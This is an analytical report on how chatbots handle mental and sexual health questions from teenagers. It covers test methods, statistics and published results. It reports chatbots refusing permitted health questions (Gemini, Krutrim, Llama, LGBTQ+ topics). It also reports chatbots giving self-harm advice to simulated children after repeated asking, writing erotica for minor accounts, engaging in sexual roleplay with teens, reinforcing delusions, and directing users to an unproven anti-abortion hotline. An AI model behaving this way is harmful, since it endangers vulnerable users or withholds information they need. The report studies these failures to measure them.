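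Failure rates measured on live traffic are usually tiny because they cover conversations on every topic, including homework and recipes. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Even if the model replied badly to a tenth of those messages, they would add only 0.005% to the failure rate across all traffic, or one reply in 20,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) used a method between the two. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then used software to label the results. It forecast that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of the total. The simulation included only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and the company says its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

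Live measurements are better for estimating how many people a problem affects, but they depend on software detecting sensitive conversations. If someone hints at suicide and neither the chatbot nor the labelling software detects it, the failure is not counted. Hard tests avoid that problem because the tester already knows which conversations are dangerous. They also give clearer comparisons between models, because failures in live use can be too rare to measure precisely, as OpenAI found in its early live trials.

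### How far graders agree

The clinicians in OpenAI's October 2025 work agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If one clinician marks 10% of all replies as undesirable and a colleague disagrees on 25% of all replies, the colleague must have marked between 15% and 35% as undesirable. A single failure rate therefore depends partly on who grades the replies, and reporting it with decimal places suggests more precision than it has. Comparisons between two models are more reliable when the same people grade both, because a grader's leniency then affects both models' rates.

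Percentage agreement can overstate how consistently clinicians judge replies. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would still agree on about 68% of them.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models, using the same instructions and scoring guide. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum acceptable.

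The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD. Much of the disagreement was systematic, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different priorities, including safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context. Averaging their scores would hide a real dispute about what a good reply is. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession, but many tests use three or fewer graders.

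Raters agree more when the question is narrower. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among people who judged replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. These raters were not specialists, but they applied criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. In the NOHARM study, the three physicians' scores for clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions fell within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. Raters can agree more easily on whether a patient needs a blood test than on how directive a reply to a suicidal person should be.

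Language models can also make large errors as graders. When the grader in the VERA-MH study disagreed with a clinician, the most common mismatch was between opposite ends of the scale. In about a fifth of 232 disagreements, the model's rating was high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice.

Agreement with experts does not guarantee a good measure either. In IatroBench, Gemini 3 Flash found no harm from omission in 477 of 551 replies (87%) that a more structured grading procedure had marked down. Two physicians who used the same scoring guide as Gemini agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras traced the problem to the guide, which limited the penalty for a refusal that pointed the user to usable help, so a better grader using the same guide would miss the same harm.

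### How precise a rate of 41% is

Even with perfect graders, a small test leaves a wide margin of error. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covered a test in which 49 of 120 replies to simulated children were harmful. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate *p* from *n* replies is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.41 and *n* = 120, the margin is about 9 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 32% to 50%.

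The true uncertainty is wider, because the formula assumes 120 independent results and the testers sent the same 30 questions to four accounts. If ChatGPT gives a harmful answer to a question on one account, it will probably do so on the others, so the extra accounts add less information than new questions would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

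Here *m* is the number of replies to each question and *ρ* is the correlation between those replies. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same medical case. If *ρ* were 0.5 here, the 120 replies would count as 48 independent ones, and the interval would be 27% to 55%. If *ρ* were 0.85, they would count as 34, and the interval would be 24% to 57%.

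Neither interval accounts for how the questions were chosen. The testers wrote the 30 questions to probe for failures, so the result does not estimate how often ChatGPT harms children in ordinary use.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. A tester would need about 59 independent prompts without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a chatbot meets the Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold for recognising clear crises.

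### From one reply to a whole conversation

OpenAI's standard tests score only the last reply in a conversation. In its newer multi-turn tests, a simulated user responds to the chatbot, and graders check every reply. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model plays a vulnerable person talking to a companion chatbot for 20 turns, and a grader decides whether each chatbot reply recognised the risk fully, partly or not at all.

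OpenAI reports these results as the share of replies that were safe, which can hide how many conversations went wrong. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 30 replies is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

A chatbot could therefore score 98% on replies while 45% of its conversations contained a failure.

Failures in real conversations are unlikely to be independent, because one bad reply can lead to more. That would concentrate the failures in fewer conversations. In the extreme case, 2% of conversations would contain only failed replies and the rest would contain none.

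The failure rate may also rise as a conversation continues. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour, examined real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one broke a requirement. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models gave fewer safe replies as users persisted with a harmful aim. If the failure rate were 2% for the first ten replies, 4% for the next ten and 6% for the last ten, and failures were otherwise independent, 71% of these 30-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. To find the real figure, a tester has to run whole conversations and count how many contain a failure.

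## How often filters fail on mental health questions

Depending on the test, reviewers have judged from about 1% to 82% of chatbots' replies to mental health questions harmful or inappropriate. The lowest figures come from companies that sent a model one message with an obvious risk. The highest comes from campaigners who posed as children and kept asking after ChatGPT declined. Chatbots now usually respond well to someone who says outright that they want to die, but they do worse when the danger is unspoken or emerges slowly.

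### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult conversations. The table gives OpenAI's scores as failure rates, so a self-harm score of 0.933 appears as 6.7%.

| Topic | August version | October version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
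| Self-harm: stated intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

In the August column, the model does far worse on psychosis than on self-harm, but the choice of cases probably explains part of the gap. The sets on psychosis and emotional reliance were new, so they probably tested the August model where it was weakest, while OpenAI had already had time to work on the older self-harm cases. By October the model did worst on self-harm instructions, where one reply in nine broke the rules.

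OpenAI also published a combined compliance rate for suicide and self-harm, which rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The resulting 9% non-compliance rate is between the two self-harm rates in the table.

Anthropic's December 2025 results for suicide and self-harm show how much failure rates depend on the form of the test. The table gives the share of cases in which each version of Claude did not respond appropriately.

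| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Simulated conversation of several turns | 44% | 22% | 14% |
| Real conversation that an older Claude had begun | 64% | 27% | 30% |

Opus 4.5 failed ten times as often in simulated conversations as on single messages. In the last test, Anthropic had the newer model continue real conversations that users had shared with the company. The model therefore had to detect the danger and recover from any mistakes in the earlier replies.

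Claude Opus 4.5 declined only 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics, or about one in 1,300, so Claude's low failure rate on single messages did not come from refusing everything.

### What the 2026 system cards add

All these models now have successors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reports that it did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test. In simulated conversations, it improved on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. On the under-18 tests, it improved in all six categories, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

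OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model usually has to combine small signs from several messages to recognize what the user intends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports significant gains on all of these test sets. It also reports that Astra was better at avoiding unnecessary refusals, so the improvement did not come simply from extra caution.

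The smaller models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, improved less. In the simulated mental health conversations, they did about as well as the models they replaced. Sol improved in all six under-18 categories. Luna improved in five and scored slightly lower on self-harm, though the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. A family reading about the largest model's safety results therefore needs to know which model their child is using.

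Most of these tests concern emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (23 September 2026) presented a public benchmark that also covers ordinary problems, such as a difficult relationship or supporting someone else. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI argued that because earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria, they don't fully show how models handle the full range of mental health conversations.

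The benchmark soon became part of OpenAI's release tests, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, has a section on it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next large model on 17 November. At this pace, most outside studies describe models that their makers have already replaced.

### Campaigners posing as children

The newest outside test is *Safety Not Found*, published in November 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning nonprofit. Its researchers simulated four children talking to ChatGPT and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, which is the 41% failure rate discussed earlier. After the simulated children persisted, the count rose to 98 of 120 (82%).

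If the second total includes every question that drew a harmful first answer, persistence turned 49 of the 71 acceptable answers (69%) into harmful ones. This is arguably the more worrying result, because a first refusal protects a child only if the chatbot keeps refusing. Most teenagers would not use a tester's tactics, but someone in distress may well ask again.

According to Newsroom America, the harmful replies included advice on self-harm and a farewell letter written for a simulated 13-year-old. It also reported the centre's finding that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases", yet two of the four parents in the test received alerts. These could both be true if "cases" refers to dangerous conversations rather than parents, since a parent who received one alert after several such conversations would not have been told about most of them.

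A month earlier, the Youth AI Safety Institute had found that ChatGPT for Teens generally withheld self-harm methods but often omitted crisis referrals. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the centre chose questions likely to expose failures, while many of the Institute's prompts described symptoms that warranted a referral.

The centre had run a similar test in 2025, when it was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate. For *Fake Friend*, its researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one concerned with self-harm, one with an eating disorder and one with drugs and alcohol. They wrote 20 prompts for each, sent them repeatedly and classed 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful. Education Week (2025) reported that 47% of the harmful replies, or about a quarter of all replies, led to a follow-up message from the chatbot that encouraged further harmful behaviour.

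The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the researchers' chats with ChatGPT. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave a detailed, personalized plan for it.

Of the 1,200 replies, 562 were not harmful, so Imran Ahmed, the centre's chief executive, overstated the problem when he called the guardrails "completely ineffective". The filters were still far too unreliable for a child looking for dangerous advice. OpenAI said in response to the report that it was still working on these situations.

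The fall from 53% in 2025 to 41% in 2026 is weak evidence that ChatGPT improved, because the centre changed both the questions and the way it collected replies. It collected the 1,200 earlier replies through OpenAI's developer API, which bypasses some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. The 2026 test used the app itself, with protections for teenagers that did not exist in 2025. The 41% is a poor result given that these additional protections could have stopped harmful answers.

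### Suicide questions at five levels of risk

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *Psychiatric Services*, 2025) tested whether chatbots become more cautious as questions about suicide become more dangerous. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and several universities wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinicians sorted them into five levels by how likely a direct answer was to help someone harm themselves. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies. They recorded whether each reply answered the question or avoided it, for instance by declining or giving a hotline number.

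The chatbots did well at the extremes. None of them directly answered any question at the highest risk level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. But the odds of a direct answer to low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk questions did not differ statistically significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. The chatbots therefore showed little sign of adjusting to differences in risk below the highest level.

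That conclusion needs some caution because the thirty questions were spread over five levels. With only a handful at each level, the test could have missed a modest difference between levels.

The three chatbots also differed in how often they answered directly overall. After adjustment for risk level, Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about one-eleventh of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT answered a certain kind of question directly 70% of the time, those ratios would imply about 82% for Claude and 17% for Gemini.

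A chatbot that answers fewer questions is not necessarily safer. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics about suicide, which would frustrate a student writing an essay or a parent trying to understand the risk to their child. Claude's readiness to answer was useful for such questions but dangerous when the questions were riskier.

A chatbot can avoid answering a dangerous question and still fail the person who asked it. Santos, Shah and colleagues examined this in a study for a therapist-training programme, described in Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* (2025) and since published in *Practice Innovations*. They gave six general-purpose chatbots messages from people at high risk and checked whether each reply acknowledged the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the person to get help, named a specific resource and invited them to keep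 talking. Most of the chatbots showed empathy, but few consistently offered practical help or invited the person to keep talking. Claude did best overall.

### Companion chatbots and mental health apps

The largest difference is between general-purpose and companion chatbots. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues posed as teenagers with urgent problems. They tested 25 chatbots on three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, in 75 conversations.

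| | General-purpose chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 83% | 22% |
| Referred the teenager to specific help | 73% | 11% |

These percentages are imprecise because they come from 75 conversations, and they combine all three situations. But a gap of about 60 percentage points on both measures is too large for a few unusual conversations to explain.

A likely explanation is the purpose of the products. A companion chatbot's maker trains or instructs it to stay in character, and a character such as a jealous boyfriend or a fantasy villain would not normally give out a helpline number. The maker can override the character in an emergency, but only if a filter detects that the user is no longer role-playing. A teenager might write "i dont want to be here anymore" in the middle of a story. That could be dialogue or a true statement, and a chatbot that treats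 it as dialogue will continue the scene.

Products sold for mental health are not automatically safer. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested 29 chatbots in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, using messages that showed gradually increasing suicide risk, based on a standard clinical scale. None met the researchers' full standard for a crisis response, 15 met a more relaxed standard, and 14 met neither. The most common problems were failing to give emergency contact details and understanding context poorly.

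That none of the 29 chatbots met the full standard sounds worse than it is, because a chatbot could fail over one missing element. The 14 that failed the relaxed standard are stronger evidence, and they make up nearly half of a group of products that people might reasonably turn to in a crisis.

ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026, had a similar problem with its crisis banner. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) found that the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases that involved suicidal thoughts. It appeared more often when the patient had not mentioned a particular method than when they had, even though a specific plan usually means greater danger. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

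Fourteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The reversed pattern is harder to dismiss, and changing the threshold would not correct it. If the filter gives more dangerous messages lower scores, lowering the threshold would flag the less dangerous ones first.

### Whether suicide gets better answers than other conditions

In a November 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. The chatbots had improved at answering single, explicit messages about suicide and self-harm. They were much less reliable on anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, and their performance declined in longer conversations. In one conversation, a simulated user believed she had a tool that could predict the future, a belief that could be a sign of psychosis, and Gemini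 responded with enthusiasm.

OpenAI objected that the assessment did not reflect all its safeguards, such as crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents. Meta said that the testers had finished before it introduced important updates. Both objections have some merit, but neither addresses the main finding that the chatbots often did not recognise a crisis. Hotlines and alerts depend on the system recognising one.

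OpenAI's scores from the previous month appear to contradict the assessment, but OpenAI counted only replies that its policy disallowed, so a reply that missed a symptom could still pass. The October model gave disallowed replies in 7.4% of hard conversations about psychosis and mania, about the same rate as for stated self-harm intent and lower than for self-harm instructions.

The evidence on eating disorders is more consistent. Astra made some of its largest under-18 gains on this topic, which suggests that the earlier model had more room to improve. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT usually named a hotline in replies about suicide and self-harm but never in replies about eating disorders. Comparing only hotlines exaggerates the gap, because ChatGPT offered some kind of resource almost as often for both. A doctor may also help someone with an eating disorder more than a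 suicide hotline would.

How often filters fail probably depends more on how explicitly users describe the problem than on their diagnosis. People who are suicidal sometimes say so in words that a classifier can easily detect, but someone with an eating disorder may ask for help with what sounds like a healthy goal, and someone who is manic may not think anything is wrong. For example, a 16-year-old might write, "havent slept in 4 days and i feel AMAZING. taking out all my savings for my business, help me write the plan?" The request is for a business plan, and the evidence of mania is in the details around it. A helpful, encouraging reply would make matters worse.

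Psychosis and mania also require a different skill from the model. It can avoid giving self-harm instructions by leaving information out, but to respond well to a delusion it has to disagree tactfully with someone who is certain, often over many messages, despite training that rewards helpful and agreeable replies. mpathic, a company that works on AI safety, found a related weakness when it tested chatbots in conversations about misinformation. According to a press release carried by WBOC, an American broadcaster, the chatbots often reinforced questionable beliefs and could amplify flawed reasoning over several turns. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but they are consistent with the results from Anthropic and Common Sense Media.

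The same difficulty affects indirect questions about suicide. The RAND study found that chatbots distinguished poorly between intermediate levels of risk, and ChatGPT Health's banner appeared less often in the more dangerous cases. A chatbot that responds correctly to "I want to kill myself" may still miss the risk when a teenager says she has started giving away her things and asks how to word the notes that go with them.

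### Why none of these figures is a teenager's own risk

An ordinary teenager who uses ChatGPT will get harmful answers less often than the 41% or even the 7% found in testing, because the testers chose questions on which they expected failures, and most teenagers mostly ask about other things. How often a teenager gets a harmful answer depends on what kinds of conversations they have and how often the chatbot fails in each kind. The table shows this with invented figures for 1,000 conversations.

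| Kind of conversation | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework and other everyday topics | 950 | 0% | 0 |
| Mental health, no serious danger | 45 | 2% | 0.9 |
| Mental health, serious but unstated danger | 5 | 40% | 2.0 |

The overall failure rate is 0.3%, but it is 5.8% among conversations about mental health and 40% among the dangerous ones. A company could accurately publish the first figure, and a campaign group the last, for the same chatbot. The average also doesn't show differences between teenagers. Most would never have any of the five dangerous conversations, while one unhappy 15-year-old might have all of them.

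We cannot fill in this table from the published figures. The failure rates come from different models, and some testers used adult accounts or developer access without the teenage protections. Simulated teenagers may also write more clearly than real ones, who use private slang, leave things out and return to a subject days later. If so, the tests are too easy for the filters. But some testers make them too hard by persisting with methods few teenagers would think of, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

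Someone with access to real conversations could measure the failure rate by having clinicians judge the replies in a random sample of teenagers' chats, including ones that no classifier had flagged. The makers of the mental health app Ash did something similar when clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations. Serious danger is much rarer on a general-purpose chatbot, so the sample would have to be far larger, and the chatbot's maker would have to protect the teenagers' privacy. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI already tracks its models' performance before and after release. OpenAI could therefore publish an estimate for users under 18, with the number of conversations reviewed and the share in which clinicians found that ChatGPT had missed a danger.

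## Sexual health questions: harmful answers and blocked answers

Sexual health questions are harder to filter than requests for self-harm instructions, which a filter can block for everyone because nobody needs them for their health. A chatbot must not write erotica for minors or role-play as their romantic partner, and it must not describe a child sexually for any user. But minors may need to know how condoms work, what chlamydia does, what counts as consent or how to report abuse. The forbidden and useful replies share much of their vocabulary and differ mainly in whether they arouse or inform.

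Withholding information is also more harmful on sexual health questions than on mental health questions. A user who isn't told the time limit for emergency contraception can miss it and become pregnant, whereas refusing to describe a method of self-harm makes the user safer.

### Which questions deserve an answer

The table sorts five invented messages from a 15-year-old girl.

| Message | Response | Reason |
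|---|---|---|
| "can u get an std from a toilet seat" | Answer | It is an ordinary factual question, and the reply can add when to get tested |
| "i think i like girls. is that normal" | Answer | Nothing in it is sexual, and she needs a plain yes |
| "im pregnant and cant tell my parents. can i get an abortion" | Answer with care | The law depends on where she lives, and someone may be pressuring her |
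| "my bf is 22 and gets mad when i say no" | Answer with care | She may be describing abuse and needs to know it is not her fault and who can help |
| "can u pretend to be my boyfriend tonight" | Refuse | It asks for romantic roleplay with a minor |

If she gave any more detail, the fourth message would be the one a crude filter was most likely to block, because it could then trigger a category such as OpenAI's "sexual/minors". But refusing to answer this message could also do the most damage, since she may not have told anyone else.

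The third is the most disputed. Opponents of abortion would move it to "refuse", and some would do the same with questions about contraception. Refusing the fifth is much less controversial, and the chatbot can still talk with her about relationships or loneliness after declining the part.

### Sexual content that reached minors

In April 2025, the news site TechCrunch found that ChatGPT would produce erotica for accounts registered to minors, including one for a fictional 13-year-old. According to the technology site Hypertext, OpenAI said that its rules limited erotica to narrow contexts such as scientific or historical writing, but a bug had allowed replies outside those rules, and it was deploying a fix. So the rule was sound, but the model's replies broke it, and no later check stopped them from reaching the accounts.

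Meta's own rules allowed harmful answers. The Wall Street Journal had reported by April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual roleplay with teenagers. In August, according to Common Dreams, Reuters revealed an internal document whose rules allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Senator Markey's office said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the document. Meta told the news outlet Semafor that it does not allow content that sexualises children and that it had removed "erroneous" notes from the document.

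A test that scored replies against Meta's own policy, as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks do with OpenAI's, would have passed those conversations.

Adults can also misuse a companion chatbot to create a romantic character who is a child. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that offering such a product would not be "advisable or defensible", according to court documents described in a report on LexisNexis. Meta's global safety head agreed that staff should push to block it. Age prediction doesn't help here because the user is an adult, so the filter has to work out the character's age instead.

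Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, testified that its chatbots had broken content policies in up to 67% of Meta's internal tests, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The rate was highest for child sexual exploitation. But Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported that Meta had not released the tested product, so the figure does not describe what teenagers encountered. It does show that the model needed far more protection than its training provided.

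A New Mexico jury found against Meta in spring 2026, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). That case was mainly about predators on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict provides little evidence of how well Meta's chatbot filters work.

Both companies tightened their rules after the 2025 reports. Meta said it would stop its chatbots from simulating sexual situations with minors on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. OpenAI added its under-18 rules, but in October 2025 its chief executive announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, as Fortune (2025) reported.

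OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT depended on keeping minors out. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that OpenAI's age estimation misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Such errors could have given teenagers access to erotica. OpenAI dropped the plan in 2026, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*. The error rate still matters because the same kind of estimate helps decide who gets the teenage version of ChatGPT, though OpenAI may have improved it since.

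ChatGPT's behavior on accounts it treats as teenage has clearly changed since April 2025. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, it refused sexual and romantic roleplay on these accounts. That result can't be generalized to companion chatbots.

### Where the "64% accurate" figure comes from

A chatbot that avoids sexual content can still give bad health advice. *Chatbots & Sexual Health 101*, a factsheet from the Canadian sexual health organisation Action Canada, warns that ChatGPT was "only accurate 64% of the time" on sexual health questions in one study. Most readers would misunderstand this figure, which comes from *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* (Latt, Aung and colleagues, 2025).

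The researchers collected questions that people had asked the Melbourne Sexual Health Centre by phone between January and April 2024. They put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on the now very old GPT-3.5, and to two other chatbots, Alice and Azure. These two used the same family of models but also had instructions and information from the clinic's website and Australian treatment guidelines. Three sexual health physicians judged the answers. They counted "mostly correct" answers as correct and "partially correct" ones as incorrect.

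| Chatbot | Correct: all 192 questions | Correct: 114 general questions | Correct: 78 questions about the clinic | Acceptably safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64.8% | 82.2% | 39.3% | 94.3% |
| Alice | 85.2% | 90.1% | 78.2% | 96.4% |
| Azure | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.2% | 97.9% |

ChatGPT lost most of its marks on questions about details such as the clinic's opening hours, which it could not have known. On general sexual health it was right 82% of the time, which is well above 64% but still too low for someone deciding whether to get tested. The physicians also judged about one in 18 ChatGPT answers unacceptable on safety. That figure is missing from the factsheet, though it may be more important than the accuracy figures.

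The nurses who had taken the calls were right on 98.5% of the questions. The comparison somewhat favours the nurses, because they worked at the clinic the callers were asking about and the reviewers could recognise their answers, which were in note form. The published margin of error, which gives a range of 61% to 69% for ChatGPT, is too narrow because it counts the three physicians' ratings of each answer as separate results. Counting each of the 192 answers once would give a range of about 58% to 72%.

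The researchers set Azure to use only the information they supplied, and it said so when it could not answer. It had the best safety score but did worse than plain ChatGPT on general questions. Its overall score rose from 69% to 79% when the researchers excluded the questions it could not answer.

### Newer studies on contraception and abortion

The most recent test of contraceptive advice had much better results. In January 2026, Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer gave ten invented cases to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to OpenEvidence, a medical search tool (*The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, 2026). Two gynaecologists compared the answers with clinical guidelines. All three systems included every essential point in all ten cases and recommended nothing unsafe. In one case, a woman had vomited an hour after taking an emergency contraceptive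 pill, and all three correctly advised another dose.

The researchers estimate that ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 72%. The cases were also easy for a safety filter. The patients were aged 22 to 35, the messages used medical terms, and each ended with a question a doctor might ask, about how the chatbot would advise the patient. A teenager is more likely to write, "threw up after the pill my friend gave me. does it still work??" The chatbot would first have to ask which pill she took, and the study did not test whether it would.

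There is less evidence on infections beyond the Melbourne questions. Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot answers about the vaccine for HPV, a common sexually transmitted virus. Their paper, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, describes earlier findings on chatbots' health answers as mixed, with some answers better than physicians' and others hard to read or containing major errors.

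The worst recent results concern abortion. In August 2025, the American watchdog group Campaign for Accountability asked ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity two questions each about changing one's mind after taking mifepristone, the first of the two medicines in a medication abortion. Its report, *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025), says that seven of the ten answers gave the number of a hotline belonging to Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation.

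The hotline promotes "abortion pill reversal", a hormone treatment that medical bodies consider unproven and potentially harmful. Researchers halted a 2020 trial of it after three participants bled so heavily that they needed an ambulance. Only one of the ten answers mentioned that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone, which anyone considering the treatment would need to know. Meta AI attributed the hotline's number to an organisation that does not exist.

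Most safety filters would pass these answers, because they are polite, contain nothing explicit and direct the user to a helpline. A test that credits any hotline number would count them as successes. Campaign for Accountability did not test where the chatbots learned the advice, but it plausibly suggests that they learned it from the hundreds of anti-abortion websites that promote it, which far outnumber the medical pages that correct it.

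Because seven out of ten is a result from so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Both questions were about changing one's mind, so the result does not apply to abortion advice in general. Still, the problem seems to have persisted. Salon's *AI’s abortion misinformation problem* (2026), a commentary published a year after the test, shows a chatbot answering a question about abortion clinics with details of a crisis pregnancy centre, a kind of organisation that tries to dissuade women from having abortions.

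In the interview study *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often made decisions based solely on the replies.

### A chatbot's views on teenage sexting

A chatbot's answer can give a teenager a distorted picture even if each sentence is accurate. For *Examining Conservative Attitudes in AI Conversations About Teen Sexting*, Ricon and Cohen (2025) gave one chatbot a questionnaire about adolescents who send each other sexual messages or pictures, then interviewed it. Its answers emphasized the risks, often linked sexting to crimes such as child pornography, and presented it as far riskier for girls than for boys. They covered the basics of consent but did not clearly separate agreeing to send a picture from agreeing to let others see it.

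Part of this criticism depends on the researchers' values. They wanted the chatbot to give more weight to sexting's benefits for healthy sexual development, and many parents and lawyers would disagree. In places where a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is illegal even if she took it herself, a chatbot answering her questions about sexting should mention the legal risk.

The point about consent is much stronger. Suppose a girl writes, "i sent my bf a pic and now his friends have it." A reply about the dangers of sending pictures comes too late and implies that she is to blame. She needs to be told that he had no right to share it, how to report the image, and which adult might help.

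Spark & Stitch Institute's *Pressure to Share*, written by educators, argues that dire warnings do not seem to deter teenagers from sexting, do not prepare them for repeated requests, and make them less likely to tell an adult when something goes wrong.

Ricon and Cohen studied a single chatbot and finished their article in 2024, so their findings can't be assumed to apply to current models. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with several newer chatbots.

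### Measured refusal rates

In the clearest comparison between chatbots, a 2026 study in *The Journal of Sexual Medicine*, Mondal and colleagues asked free chatbots the same 20 sexual health questions. *Study Looks into Which Free AI Chatbots Can Be Trusted*, a summary by SMSNA, a society of sexual medicine specialists, reports how many questions each chatbot left unanswered.

| Chatbot | Unanswered, of 20 |
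|---|---|
| Krutrim (an Indian chatbot) | 14 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot | 2 |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI, Perplexity | 0 |

The questions that some chatbots skipped included ones about orgasm. The researchers suspect that companies have added content blocks to free public services because of concern about AI sexual partners. If so, filters meant for erotica are blocking health questions. Answering all 20 questions doesn't show that a chatbot never refuses them, since one that refused 10% of such questions would still have about a one in eight chance of answering them all. The summary doesn't mention users stating their ages, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT or Meta AI would have answered a 14-year-old.

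For *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers asked language models to answer an abortion survey as 627 imaginary women. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, was the only one that refused, and it did so for 8% to 10% of the women in each of three runs. Although the survey was the same for all the women, the model refused for 61% of those who had not finished high school but only 4% of those with some college education. Perhaps it took little schooling as a sign of youth, since it wrote in some refusals that the request involved a minor.

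*The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects models' cultural knowledge, found that models refused 42% of questions on LGBTQ+ subjects, the highest rate for any sensitive topic, compared with 22% for gender equality. The models were reasonably accurate when they did answer, so they were refusing questions they could have answered correctly. But the questions were about a society's values, such as how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that declines to give a number may still tell a teenager what bisexual means.

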